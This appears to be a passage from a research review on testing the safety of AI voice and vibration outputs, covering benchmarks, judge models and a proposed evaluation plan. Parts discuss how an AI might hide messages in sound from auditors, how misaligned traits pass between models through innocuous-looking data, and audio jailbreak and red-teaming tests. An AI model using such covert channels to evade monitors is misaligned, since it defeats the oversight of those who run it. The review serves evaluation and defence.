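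The limit does not show whether a particular system has achieved such a small ε. Achieving one is hard with speech because nobody knows the exact probabilities of ordinary recordings. Someone who hides a message using a poor estimate of them may leave traces. The auditor doesn't know these probabilities either, and estimating them is harder if the suspected sender is the AI model itself, because there may be no recordings from that model that are known to be free of messages. The auditor could compare the model with an earlier version, but the two would also differ in harmless ways.

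Cachin's observer only examines the content, but a company running a voice assistant can also alter it. The company could pass all the speech through a neural codec, which might destroy a hidden message without anyone detecting it, though the company's own watermark might not survive either. It could also check the assistant's code and logs, or look for a device that is receiving the messages. An auditor who has only the recordings and finds no hidden message can't conclude that there was none.

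### Ultrasonic beacons and GibberLink

Devices already send data to each other by sound. An ultrasonic beacon is a short code played at or above the upper limit of human hearing, and a phone app can pick it up through the microphone. Shops can use these beacons to tell which customers are nearby, and advertisers can use them to learn which television adverts a phone's owner has been near.

In March 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent warning letters to 12 app developers whose apps contained code from SilverPush. The code could listen for beacons in television audio even when someone wasn't using the app, and so record what they watched. The FTC warned the developers that they could be breaking the law if their apps did this while giving users the impression that they didn't. SilverPush told the FTC that no programmes aimed at US households contained its beacons at the time.

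The following year, Daniel Arp and colleagues at the Technical University of Braunschweig found 234 Android apps that listened for such beacons in the background. They also detected beacons in 4 of the 35 shops they visited in two European cities, but found none in television streams from seven countries.

These beacons, unlike good steganography, are easy to detect with a suitable microphone because they stand out at frequencies where a room normally has little sound.

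GibberLink lets AI agents exchange data openly by sound. Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko built it at a London hackathon in February 2025. In their demonstration, one AI agent phones a hotel to arrange a wedding and another answers. After establishing that both are AI, they agree aloud to switch to a more efficient method and continue in loud chirps. Screens show the text of each message.

The developers had programmed the switch, and the chirps came from ggwave, an existing open-source program for sending data by sound. The demonstration spread widely online, and some viewers mistakenly thought the machines had invented a secret language. Anyone with ggwave could decode the chirps, but a person in the room would need the program or the screens to follow the conversation. A monitor that received only a speech transcript would also miss it.

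Ggwave's chirps aren't much faster than talking. They carry about 8 to 16 characters a second, compared with around 14 for ordinary speech. Their main advantage is avoiding speech recognition and synthesis, which take more computing and can introduce errors.

### Traits that pass between models

In all these examples, people designed the signal. In some experiments, AI agents communicating in text have hidden information from an observer, but there appears to be no published case of an AI system doing so in sound on its own initiative.

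Models can also pass on a trait without sending a message. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a language model, the "teacher", that it loved owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers. They trained a second copy of the original model, the "student", on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a teacher that hadn't been told it loved owls had no such effect.

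Harmful traits passed on in the same way. The researchers trained a GPT-4.1 teacher on insecure code, which made it behave worse in general. They then had it generate numbers and removed those with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful or hostile answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. Training on the teacher's written solutions to school maths problems passed the trait on too, even though the researchers had kept only correct solutions that looked harmless.

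The numbers don't seem to contain a code that any reader could learn. In most of the experiments, the student picked up the trait only if it came from the same original model as the teacher. Models also didn't pick it up when the researchers put the numbers in the prompt instead of training on them. Cloud and colleagues distinguish the effect from steganography partly because of these results and because nobody deliberately put a message in the data.

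They also proved that any neural network can be affected in this way if the teacher and student start out identical. The simplest case shows why. Suppose training changes the teacher's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by a small amount t. For a given example, let g be how strongly the output depends on each parameter. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about t · g (multiply the matching numbers and add up the results). If the student learns to reduce the square of that difference, its own parameters change in proportion to (t · g)g. The overlap between the two changes is

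t · (t · g)g = (t · g)² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so copying the teacher on any example never moves the student away from the teacher's change and nearly always moves it closer. This reasoning would also apply to a network that generates sound. But it covers only one small training step and doesn't show that the effect is large enough to notice.

The effect may be fragile in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied openly available models trained with LoRA, which saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. The effect was strongest when the add-on was of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the model's standing instructions. In one test, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same instructions as in training,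 but in 12.9% when it had none, not far above the 8.9% before training.

That seriously challenges the idea that traits spread easily between models, but doesn't disprove it. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the GPT results have the same explanation. Other work suggests the effect can be broader than the original experiments indicated. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between different models if the training examples cover a wide range of topics. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), researchers trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. When the trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly in later ones.

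The closest published result to an audio version involves images. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) trained student models on numbers from teacher models with a strong preference for a particular animal, colour or style. The students then interpreted prompts for an image generator. When the teacher's preference was for cats, the share of cats in images for the prompt "My favorite cute creature" rose by 8.9 percentage points. Colours and art styles barely changed. Students of a teacher with a strong dislike of cats also produced more cats, so the topic seems to pass on more reliably than the attitude to it. The training data was still text, so the experiment doesn't show that generated images or sounds can carry a trait.

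Some researchers are trying to produce a related effect in audio. *LambdaMark* (2026) describes a watermark meant to be "radioactive", meaning that a model trained on marked recordings reproduces the mark in its own output. A voice actor could use one to find out whether a company had trained a voice model on her recordings without permission. Such a watermark would show that a model can learn an inaudible feature of its training audio, but people designed that feature to be learned, unlike a trait such as a liking for owls.

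Developers of speech models have some reason to test for accidental transmission, particularly if they train a new model on speech from an older one with the same starting point. Checking transcripts of the training data wouldn't rule it out, because even inspecting the full text of the number sequences revealed nothing. Judging by Cloud and colleagues' results, a second smart speaker that overhears the first would be affected only if someone later used the recordings to train its model.

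## What current safety evaluations of audio models test

Researchers have built many safety tests for models that take in sound. Most of these tests vary the sound that goes into a model and score the words that come out, so they would miss a reply that is harmful only because of how it sounds. The main exception covers outgoing sound, but it tests safety filters instead of voice assistants.

### When only the sound reveals the risk

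*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around cases like a child asking a voice assistant how to use a power drill to make holes in a wall. The question would be harmless from an adult, and the transcript doesn't show that a child asked it. The benchmark has 22 tasks in English and Chinese on safety, fairness and privacy, divided into two tiers.

In the first tier, the risk comes from the words themselves, as when someone asks for help with a crime. The researchers gave models each item as text, as clean speech and as speech with varied voices and backgrounds, to test whether safeguards that work in text also work in speech. The models mostly refused in speech what they refused in text. Gemini-3-Pro refused 82.5% of openly harmful English requests in text and 92.1% in clean speech.

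Protection of secrets carried over less well from text to speech. When users asked Gemini-3-Pro to repeat, format or save a secret such as a password or account number, it restated the secret in 23.9% of text cases and 77.7% of clean speech cases. This is arguably not always a failure, since people can have good reasons to want an account number read back. The difference is still a concern, because a company that tested only in text would have expected the model to be much more cautious with speech.

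In the second tier, the words are harmless and only the sound signals a risk, such as the speaker being a child or other people being within earshot. A response gets credit only if it mentions this cue and then warns the user or declines. Wang and colleagues reminded every model beforehand that the right answer could depend on who was speaking, how they spoke and what was in the background.

They also ran two checks to find out why models failed. They asked each model directly about the cue, for example whether the voice belonged to a child or an adult. For two models, they also repeated the tests with the cue stated in writing. The results for Gemini-3-Pro were:

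| What the sound reveals | Recognised it when asked | Responded appropriately to the sound | Responded appropriately when told in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker is a child | 83.1% | 39.5% | 85.0% |
| A child is in the background | 84.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% |
| The speaker is slurring | 92.5% | 76.1% | 92.0% |
| The speaker is angry | 64.3% | 16.3% | 32.0% |
| Other people can overhear | 91.5% | 94.3% | 100.0% |

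Gemini-3-Pro could usually identify a speaker as a child, and it usually responded well when told in writing that the speaker was a child. Yet it gave children direct answers in 59.5% of cases. The gap was wider for Qwen3-Omni, an open model, which recognised a child's voice 90.0% of the time but responded appropriately 0.5% of the time. Testing whether a model can identify a cue is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether it acts on it.

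Anger is different because Gemini-3-Pro often failed to respond as the researchers wanted even when it was told about the anger, so most of that failure has little to do with sound. In the eavesdropper cases, Gemini-3-Pro usually warned the user that others might be listening and then answered, which shows that models can act on what they detect.

The scoring rule gives no credit to a cautious answer that never mentions the cue, which affects how some of these figures should be read. It makes almost no difference to Gemini-3-Pro's result for a child's voice, where 99% of responses were either direct answers or credited ones. For anger, about 24% of its responses were neither, and some of those may have been safe.

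Another problem with the slurring task is that it rewards models for treating slurred speech as a sign that someone is, for example, unfit to drive, when people can also slur after a stroke. A model trained to score well might refuse to give driving directions to someone with a speech impairment, and none of the 22 tasks tests for that mistake.

The fairness tasks in the second tier use two voices reading the same script, such as a description of someone's qualifications, and ask the model which speaker is better suited to a job. The models rarely stayed neutral, partly because the question pushed them to choose. When the researchers added a neutral option, the average share of neutral answers rose from 2.8% to 14.3%, which is still very low. These results fit He and colleagues' earlier finding that a speaker's voice changed GPT-4o's advice on promotion.

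### What the benchmarks score

Wang and colleagues compare seven benchmarks, including their own. Their table lists the types of risk each one covers and the conditions it tests, such as tone of voice, background noise, jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations. No column describes the sound a model generates. The seven benchmarks use only text, audio, images and video, so none involves touch.

*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) has a separate table that classifies eight earlier evaluations by whether the input was audio alone or audio with text. That table has no column for generated sound either. The evaluations may still assess how replies sound, so their scoring methods are better evidence of whether they do.

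VoxSafeBench uses a text model, DeepSeek-V3, to label the open-ended responses. Two other judge models and three people largely agreed with its labels on a sample of 480 responses, so the labels seem to measure the content of the responses reliably. But they don't measure tone of voice, so an assistant that told a child to fetch an adult would get full credit even if it spoke in a terrifying voice.

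*AudioTrust* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of problems, using more than 4,420 samples and 18 experimental set-ups. It tests safety, fairness, privacy, hallucination, robustness to poor audio, and authentication, meaning whether an impostor can fool the model. The authentication tests include cloned voices, but only as input to the model. Some Gemini models had trouble telling real speech from good clones, and stricter written instructions made every model harder to fool.

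AHELM, another broad evaluation of audio-language models, covers safety and fairness but not privacy, according to Wang and colleagues' comparison. It only partly covers tone of voice and background sound.

Even researchers who test spoken replies may discard the sound before scoring them. In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tested assistants of the kind built into smart glasses, using 2,902 harmful requests paired with short videos from the wearer's point of view. They collected both spoken and written replies from six open models. For five, the overall share of unsafe replies was almost the same in both forms. For the sixth, Baichuan-Omni-1.5, 66.2% of written replies and 72.9% of spoken replies were unsafe.

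Han and colleagues transcribed the spoken replies before a judge model scored them. Their comparison therefore shows whether a model chooses more dangerous words when it speaks, but not whether the voice made a reply more or less harmful.

### AudioGuard and outgoing sound

The clearest exception is *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026). Its benchmark, AudioSafetyBench, contains more than 10,000 labelled clips and covers both what people say to a system and what the system plays to them. Some clips contain no speech, only sounds such as gunfire or screams. Others are harmful because of the voice and the words together, such as false news in a public figure's cloned voice.

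AudioGuard is a filter designed to catch such clips. One part classifies the sound directly, while another transcribes the speech and classifies the text. Simple rules then combine the two results. A rule against false news from a cloned public figure could be

block if s ≥ a and c ≥ b,

where s is the score for a public figure's voice, c is the score for misinformation, and a and b are thresholds that the developer sets. The developer can change the rules without retraining either classifier.

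Kang and colleagues compared AudioGuard with general audio-language models that they had asked to do the same job. For clips with speech in their own benchmark, an answer counted as correct only if the labels for the sound and the words were both right. The last row below is a simple average calculated from the published figures for four earlier benchmarks:

| Test clips | AudioGuard | Gemini 3 | GPT-Audio |
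|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSafetyBench, speech | 83.2% | 35.7% | 28.9% |
| AudioSafetyBench, other sounds | 87.6% | 74.9% | 72.0% |
| AudioSafetyBench, red-teaming with ElevenLabs | 89.0% | 73.2% | 40.0% |
| Four other benchmarks | 87.6% | 83.6% | 82.3% |

Across all seven sets of clips, AudioGuard averaged 87.1% and Gemini 3 averaged 74.0%. Most of that gap comes from AudioSafetyBench, where AudioGuard leads by an average of about 25 points, compared with about 4 points on the other benchmarks. The same team designed AudioGuard and wrote AudioSafetyBench's categories, so the 4-point lead is probably a better guide to how the two models would compare elsewhere. But the other benchmarks contain fewer of the harms that AudioGuard was designed to detect, so its lead on those harms may be larger than 4 points.

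On the ElevenLabs clips, Kang and colleagues report 89.0% accuracy for sound and words together but 79.0% for sound alone. A filter can't get both labels right more often than it gets one of them right, so the two figures can't come from the same test scored the same way and need checking.

AudioGuard took 1.4 seconds per clip and Gemini 3 took 3.2, although the researchers ran AudioGuard on their own hardware and Gemini over the internet. A listener hears three or four words in 1.4 seconds at an ordinary speaking pace, so AudioGuard may be fast enough to stop a long harmful reply, but not a short one.

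This work shows that a filter can check outgoing sound, but it doesn't show how often any voice assistant produces harmful sound. The sound classifier looks for particular voices and events, so AudioGuard would probably allow an ordinary adult voice that rushed through a warning about side effects.

### Real voices in five languages

Most of these benchmarks rely on synthetic voices, and many use only English. In *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) instead recorded people reading harmful or stereotyped statements and requests in English, French, Italian, Spanish and German. Their benchmark, RedVox, pairs each recording with a short written question. RedVox also includes harmful written requests accompanied by silence or background noise.

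Of the eight models tested, OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 gave the fewest unsafe responses, 1.1%, and Mistral's Voxtral gave the most, 21.9%. All three proprietary models gave unsafe responses at most 3.1% of the time. In another 9.9% of cases, GPT-realtime-2 misunderstood the request and gave a harmless reply to something else, so its unsafe response rate might be higher if it understood those requests.

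On average, 5.1% of responses were unsafe in English and 10.0% in the other four languages, mainly because of the open models. These are all widely spoken European languages, so the gap could be larger for languages with less training data. In most of the open models, adding silence or noise to a written request also increased the share of unsafe or borderline answers. A company that adds audio input to a tested text model should therefore test it again, even if users will mostly type.

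Savoldi and colleagues also reviewed the documentation for 38 speech models, four of them proprietary. Only 11 documented a safety evaluation and the languages it covered. Three others discussed safety without naming the languages. Only three of the 38 (8%) reported testing in any language besides English. Developers may have run tests they did not publish, but outsiders can't rely on those.

### OpenAI's tests of GPT-Live

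By that standard, OpenAI published a lot about GPT-Live. It tested the model on two sets of spoken prompts, one of real recordings from users and one of synthetic speech designed to cover difficult cases under OpenAI's safety policies. The table compares OpenAI's previous voice model with GPT-Live-1, the version for paying users. Higher scores are safer.

| Topic | Real recordings | Synthetic speech |
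|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.72 → 0.91 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.57 → 0.84 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |

Emotional reliance is the topic most closely related to how a voice affects its user. Its score improved on synthetic prompts but fell on real ones. OpenAI notes that the fall was not statistically significant, but that doesn't rule out a real decline.

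OpenAI does not give the number of prompts, which would help readers judge this. If the scores are shares of acceptable responses, and the two models' results are treated as independent samples, a fall from 0.88 to 0.82 would be statistically significant with more than about 270 prompts, so the test probably used fewer. A test with about 270 prompts or fewer would miss a real fall of 0.06 at least half the time.

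GPT-Live-1's lower score on emotional reliance is more notable because OpenAI built the set of real recordings around cases that its previous models had not handled ideally, which tends to make a new model look better by comparison. The real recordings also include longer conversations and more ambiguous situations, which may be closer to how people come to depend on a chatbot. The result is weak evidence of a decline, but a good reason to run a larger test.

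OpenAI also describes the results of its red-teaming in general terms, including that its fixes held up in later rounds, but gives no figures for manipulation, scams, impersonation or altered audio. Readers can't tell how often attempts at manipulation succeeded or whether the testers considered the tone of the replies.

The system card reports no measure of whether GPT-Live changes people's opinions or choices, although OpenAI tested the persuasiveness of GPT-4o's voice in 2024. OpenAI tracked three risk categories for GPT-Live (biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), and persuasion is not one of them. The card also has no score for how warm, urgent or insistent the voice sounds, and it doesn't specify whether the scoring of replies used the audio or only the words.

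### Whether judge models use the sound

Giving the audio of each reply to a judge model that can process sound could improve these tests, but only if the judge uses the sound. Savoldi and colleagues judged RedVox responses using a transcript of each spoken request, because they consider audio-based judges worse at present.

In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) used a matched-transcript test to check whether audio models use a speaker's tone. They made two versions of a user's sentence with the same words but different emotions, and wrote a suitable reply to each. A judge model received one version and both replies, and had to choose the reply that fitted the user's tone, so guessing would be right half the time.

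Gemini-3-Pro scored highest, at only 65.3%, even though the instructions told it to pay attention to emotion. GPT-4o scored 53.8%. When Gemini-3-Pro received both versions of the sentence and had to match each to its reply, it scored 91.0%. It could evidently tell the two tones apart, but often failed to use that ability when it had only one version. Judges in ordinary safety tests usually get only one version.

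Gemini-3-Pro's result looks less bad when compared with people's scores. Seven students who had not worked on the study scored between 54% and 72% on the same kind of task, so a single sentence may not contain enough information. Results from longer conversations are stronger evidence that the judges are weak. In these conversations, the user became frustrated at different points, and the right reply depended on what had gone wrong. People scored between 87.5% and 93.9%, while no model scored above 54.5%.

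Miller and colleagues tested whether a judge accounts for the user's tone when choosing a reply. A safety tester might instead want to know whether a judge can detect a threatening tone in the assistant's voice. Detecting this could be easier, but it needs a separate test.

In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) looked at judges that score safety directly. They started with 100 safe spoken dialogues and produced 24,000 versions, each with one unsafe turn ranging from very mild to severe. They then measured how far a judge's average safety score fell at each of the five levels of severity. Their measure of sensitivity is the smallest of those falls:

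sensitivity = min over i of (s₀ − sᵢ),

where s₀ is the average score for the safe dialogues and sᵢ is the average at severity level i. A judge therefore needs to react to every level, including the one it detects least well.

The text-only model LLaMA reached 0.457 with an exact transcript, while the best of the three audio-language models in the main comparison reached 0.280. Adding sound to the transcript barely changed the sensitivity of two of these models, and the third was slightly more sensitive with sound alone. But adding sound helped judges rank the dialogues by severity in some categories, such as hate and deception.

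LLaMA's advantage almost disappeared when the transcript came from the speech recognizer Whisper, as it might in practice. LLaMA's sensitivity fell to 0.282, although the larger version of Whisper got only about 2% of the words wrong in the unsafe turns. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that a judge's decision often depends on a few important words, so a few errors can remove the evidence.

This experiment may also have been easier for the text judge than others would be. The researchers changed the words of each unsafe turn as well as its emotion, so most of the harm was probably visible in the transcript. The results don't show that a text judge would do well when harmless words are spoken in a harmful way, which it has no means of detecting.

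### Synthetic and spontaneous speech

Synthetic speech makes it easy to change one feature of a voice while keeping everything else the same, but it leaves out much of what people do when they talk. Siegel, writing for the AI data company Scale, describes a test called Audio MultiChallenge, in which people spoke freely to a model and tried to make it fail. They hesitated, interrupted and changed their minds mid-sentence. Some models scored up to 21.5% lower on these recordings than on synthetic speech, although the best Gemini models did slightly better on the real voices.

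Wang and colleagues found a much smaller difference. When three adults recorded some of the VoxSafeBench scripts, the average safety and privacy scores changed by at most 3.2 percentage points. The two results are compatible, because reading a script aloud removes most hesitations and corrections. The VoxSafeBench check suggests that artificial-sounding voices don't explain the failures it covered, but it did not test unscripted speech, children's voices or slurred speech.

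Scale's test includes questions that depend on details such as a speaker's emotion or background noise. Models did considerably worse on these than on questions about what someone had said. But systems that received only transcripts still scored up to 36% on them, according to Siegel, because the surrounding words often gave useful clues. Researchers can easily mistake such guessing for good use of sound, so a benchmark that claims to test the use of sound needs a comparison with a model that receives only text.

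Real recordings of harmful requests are hard to collect. The 52 people who contributed to RedVox were all researchers and volunteers, yet only half agreed to make their recordings public. In a follow-up survey, 61.5% said they were uncomfortable releasing recordings of themselves saying harmful things, and many worried that someone might recognise their voice. Most also felt, or probably felt, more responsible when saying a harmful request aloud than when writing it. Savoldi and colleagues suggest researchers could instead keep such recordings private and let developers submit their models for testing.

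## How an evaluation suite could cover sound, touch and other outputs

No published test suite or official guidance appears to cover both sound and vibration for everyone who receives them, but most of the parts needed for such a suite exist. A developer could record everything a product emits, run inexpensive automated tests on each new version, and reserve human trials for the products most likely to influence people's choices.

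### What official guidance covers

Official guidance contains good general advice on testing but little about non-visual output. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for outside evaluators. The guide advises them to define what they want to measure before choosing a test, work out how many test items they need, and check automated scores against human judgements. But it excludes red-teaming and tests of how a model tends to behave, and a developer would need these for most questions about voice and vibration.

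The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has two relevant drafts. NIST introduces the first, on automated tests of language models, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, where it acknowledges that such tests can't meet every objective. The second, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), presents a four-stage method for building custom assessments of many kinds of AI, including models that handle several types of data. A company could use that method for a talking wearable but would have to design the tests itself. NIST has also outlined an international standard on AI testing, intended as a general framework without detailed methods.

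NIST's test programmes have focused on text and images. In a 2024 pilot that included field tests with people, NIST (2024) accepted only language models with a text interface. A newer programme starts with models that process images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, scores text answers to text prompts. MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* describes research on prompts that combine text with an image, though the output would still be text. A pilot set of more than 7,000 of these prompts is in development. MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) gave summer 2026 as the planned date for a first research release.

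The UK AI Security Institute has come closest to covering speech with *RealityTest*, which checks whether a system admits to being an AI but does not score how it sounds. The test uses 3,152 questions that 784 people typed or spoke in five languages. When asked directly, six speech models disclosed that they were AIs between 10% and 57% of the time. Only 31% of people asked directly, and the phrasing of a question affected disclosure more than the choice of model did. A suite that relies on a few scripted questions could therefore give misleading results.

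UK AISI lists AI that could "imperceptibly influence humans" among the risks it studies. ElevenLabs is giving the UK government access to its voice models for large experiments, which may provide more evidence on voices. The experiments are meant to test whether people can tell an AI voice from a human one, and whether believing a voice is AI or human changes what they disclose.

### A test plan and its published basis

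*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the best template for the part of a suite that involves people. The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants chatted in text with Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, investments or food supplements, while the model tried to steer them towards one option. A control group read one-sided information cards instead. The researchers measured participants' beliefs and their actions, such as giving up part of a bonus payment.

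The plan below adapts that work and other published proposals to sound and touch. The right-hand column marks the parts that are a new synthesis and appear untested as part of a suite.

| Step | Published basis | New synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List outputs and receivers | Separate checks for speech synthesis and live voice agents | Adding vibration, bystanders and other devices |
| 2. Record what the product emits | Checking sound and transcript separately | Recording the room and logging vibration |
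| 3. Change only the delivery | Matched-transcript tests of a user's voice | Using them on a product's own voice and vibration before release |
| 4. Check judge models against people | Official guidance and several experiments | Checking whether judges detect pressure in outgoing speech |
| 5. Look for hidden data | Detectors for known watermarks | Planted signals and a standard way to report finding nothing |
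| 6. Test inaudible commands | Public sets of audio attacks | A rule against making new attack sounds |
| 7. Run a trial with people | Large trials of text chat | Assigning voices or vibrations at random before release |
| 8. Combine senses | Laboratory studies of illusions | Testing only combinations whose parts work alone |

### Listing and recording the outputs

A product with a loudspeaker, a vibration motor and a screen has three outputs. Pairing each output with four kinds of receiver (the user, bystanders, other devices and safety monitors) gives 12 pairs to consider. A developer can dismiss some quickly. For example, a smart lock is unlikely to respond to a buzzing wristband.

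The product's purpose determines which checks matter. Kang and colleagues distinguish a speech synthesizer, whose output a developer can screen before delivery, from a live voice agent, which needs checks on both incoming and outgoing sound. A voice-cloning service may mainly need to detect whose voice someone is trying to copy.

For each test, the developer should save the digital audio, a recording made in the room and a log of every vibration, all timed by the same clock. The shared clock matters because people interpret a buzz partly by what happened just before it, as in *Dark Haptics*.

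Test results should include the sampling rate. A room recording at 96 kHz can hold frequencies up to 48 kHz, including ultrasound that a 24 kHz audio stream can't carry, provided the microphone is sensitive to it. To capture vibrations up to 400 Hz, a motion sensor needs more than 800 samples per second. Storage is cheap. With 16 bits (2 bytes) per sample, an hour of sound at 96 kHz takes up

96,000 × 2 × 3,600 ≈ 691 million bytes,

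or about 0.7 gigabytes.

### Changing only the voice or the vibration

To test delivery, developers can take answers the product has already given and produce each one in the product's usual voice and in a neutral voice. An end-to-end model may change the words when it repeats an answer, so developers need to discard any version that doesn't match the original wording.

They also need to confirm that the voices differ in the intended way. To make emotional speech for their tests, Miller and colleagues generated several versions of the important sentences and kept the best one that passed checks on emotion and on features such as pitch and speed. They also checked that the competing replies were similar in audio quality, because a poor recording alone might have made a reply seem worse.

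A test of vibration can keep the words on the screen the same and change when the buzz comes. One group could feel a buzz straight after answering "No", and another could feel the same buzz before the question appears. Any difference in their final answers would be due to the timing.

These comparisons show how a voice or buzz can affect people, but not how often the product would use it that way. Akbulut and colleagues measured the two separately. They found that 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, when they told it to use such techniques. The share was 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. How often the model used the techniques didn't consistently predict whether people changed their minds. A suite would therefore need to count how often the product sounds urgent and separately test how that urgency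 affects people.

### Checking judge models against listeners

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automated scoring tends to push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. For speech, that is usually the transcript. A judge model that takes audio as input could help, but only after people have scored a representative sample of the same clips.

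Akbulut and colleagues checked their text judge on 499 replies that had 5,401 annotations from crowd-workers, plus others from experts and their own team. They then used the judge only for conversations about public policy, the subject they had validated it on. A developer should be equally cautious about using a judge validated on English speech to score Hindi speech.

Separate tests can help show why a judge does badly. In one test, Miller and colleagues asked each judge to name the user's emotion from the sound. In another, they told it the emotion in writing and asked it to pick the right reply. On single sentences, when Gemini-3-Pro had passed both tests, it still failed the full task 26% of the time. GPT-4o more often failed to recognise the emotion.

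When a problem is rare, most of a judge's alarms can also be false. Suppose 1% of 10,000 replies sound threatening, and a judge catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 80 replies correctly and 495 wrongly, so only about one in seven flags would be right. People would have to listen to the flagged replies, and to a random sample of the others to estimate how many threatening ones the judge had missed.

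The test clips should also include harmless sounds that resemble harmful ones. Kang and colleagues used examples such as sirens in films and sensitive words in educational material. A clip of an assistant reading a ghost story in a frightening voice would also be useful.

### Hidden data and inaudible commands

Testers searching for hidden data should start with the signals the developer expects. They can run the product's own watermark detector, then detectors for other known watermarks, and then look for signals nobody can explain. They can also add an openly available watermark to some recordings to check whether the search still works after the sound has passed through the loudspeaker and the room.

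If testers find no hidden message, they should report which detectors they ran, how many hours of audio they checked and the sampling rate. Even a thorough search can't rule out a well-hidden message.

For inaudible commands, testers should use existing public test sets rather than create new attack sounds. VoxSafeBench has a task with overlapping speech, and Kang and colleagues tested AudioGuard on two public sets of audio attacks, AdvWave and Jailbreak-AudioBench. These cover attempts to get unsafe answers better than they cover commands from a stranger, so even a system that scores well has not been tested for the full risk.

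### Combining sound, touch and sight

Testing every combination would be wasteful. Five voice styles and four vibration patterns already make 20 pairs, and adding a screen would create more combinations. A sensible rule is to test a combination only if each part has shown an effect by itself.

Such a trial would need four groups: voice alone, vibration alone, both and neither. Testing whether two effects reinforce each other takes about four times as many participants as detecting a single effect of the same size, because it means comparing two differences, each with its own random error.

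The rule could miss effects that occur only when outputs are combined, such as the McGurk effect, in which seeing mismatched lip movements changes the speech sound a person hears. Developers of talking animated faces should therefore check that the lips match the speech. This check doesn't require a large trial.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 25% of people accept an offer when a device reads it in a neutral voice, and the developer wants to know whether the usual voice raises this to 35%. For an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

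n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% chance. The part in square brackets reflects how much yes-or-no answers vary from person to person. With these numbers,

n = 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 325.4,

which rounds up to 326 people per group, or 652 in total. If 29% of results were unusable, as in Frantzi and colleagues' spoken experiment, the developer would have to recruit about 460 per group. Detecting a rise from 25% to 30% would take about 1,250 per group.

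Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that a voice is harmless. If 25% of each group of 326 accepted, the 95% uncertainty range for the difference would still run from -6.6 to +6.6 percentage points.

A developer could instead decide beforehand to hold the product back unless the range excludes a rise of 10 points. With 326 people per group, a voice with no effect would pass about 84% of the time, and a voice that really raised acceptance by 10 points would pass only about 2.5% of the time. The 10-point limit is a judgement, and a stricter limit would be reasonable for a product with millions of users. With a 5-point limit, the trial would need about 1,180 people per group for a voice with no effect to pass 80% of the time.

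A result from one country or subject may not apply to another. Akbulut and colleagues found that outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A single session may also miss gradual effects. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* reports that people in longer studies came to seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Companion products therefore need trials that last weeks.

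### Consent, debriefing and children

Researchers can't ethically cause the serious harm they are trying to prevent, so Akbulut and colleagues used small stakes and made-up supplements, funds and charities. UK participants in the policy studies, for example, believed they could donate part of a £3 bonus. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the work. Such a trial can show that a voice changes decisions, but whether the voice would cause significant harm, a condition of the EU ban, is a separate judgement.

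Participants in a trial of voice or vibration can't know its exact purpose beforehand, because knowing it might change their reactions. The researchers can still ask them to agree to use a device that speaks and vibrates, tell them that some details are being withheld, and let them stop at any time. The researchers should also limit the volume.

Afterwards, participants need a full explanation. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed people with a video and written information, and used a compulsory quiz to check that they had understood. Researchers whose trial shifts opinions on a real subject could also ask for those opinions again after the debriefing and let people withdraw their data.

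Sound also reaches people who haven't agreed to take part, so early trials should happen in a laboratory, and everyone in the household should have to agree before a trial at home. Participants should include people who rely on sound or touch alone, and the consent forms should be ones they can use without help.

Children need stricter protection. Developers can test how a product responds to a child by playing it synthetic child voices, as VoxSafeBench does, without involving children. They shouldn't test whether persuasive voices or vibrations work on children. For a product meant for children, researchers could study simpler questions, such as whether a child understands that the voice is a machine and feels able to refuse it. That would still require a parent's permission and the child's own agreement.

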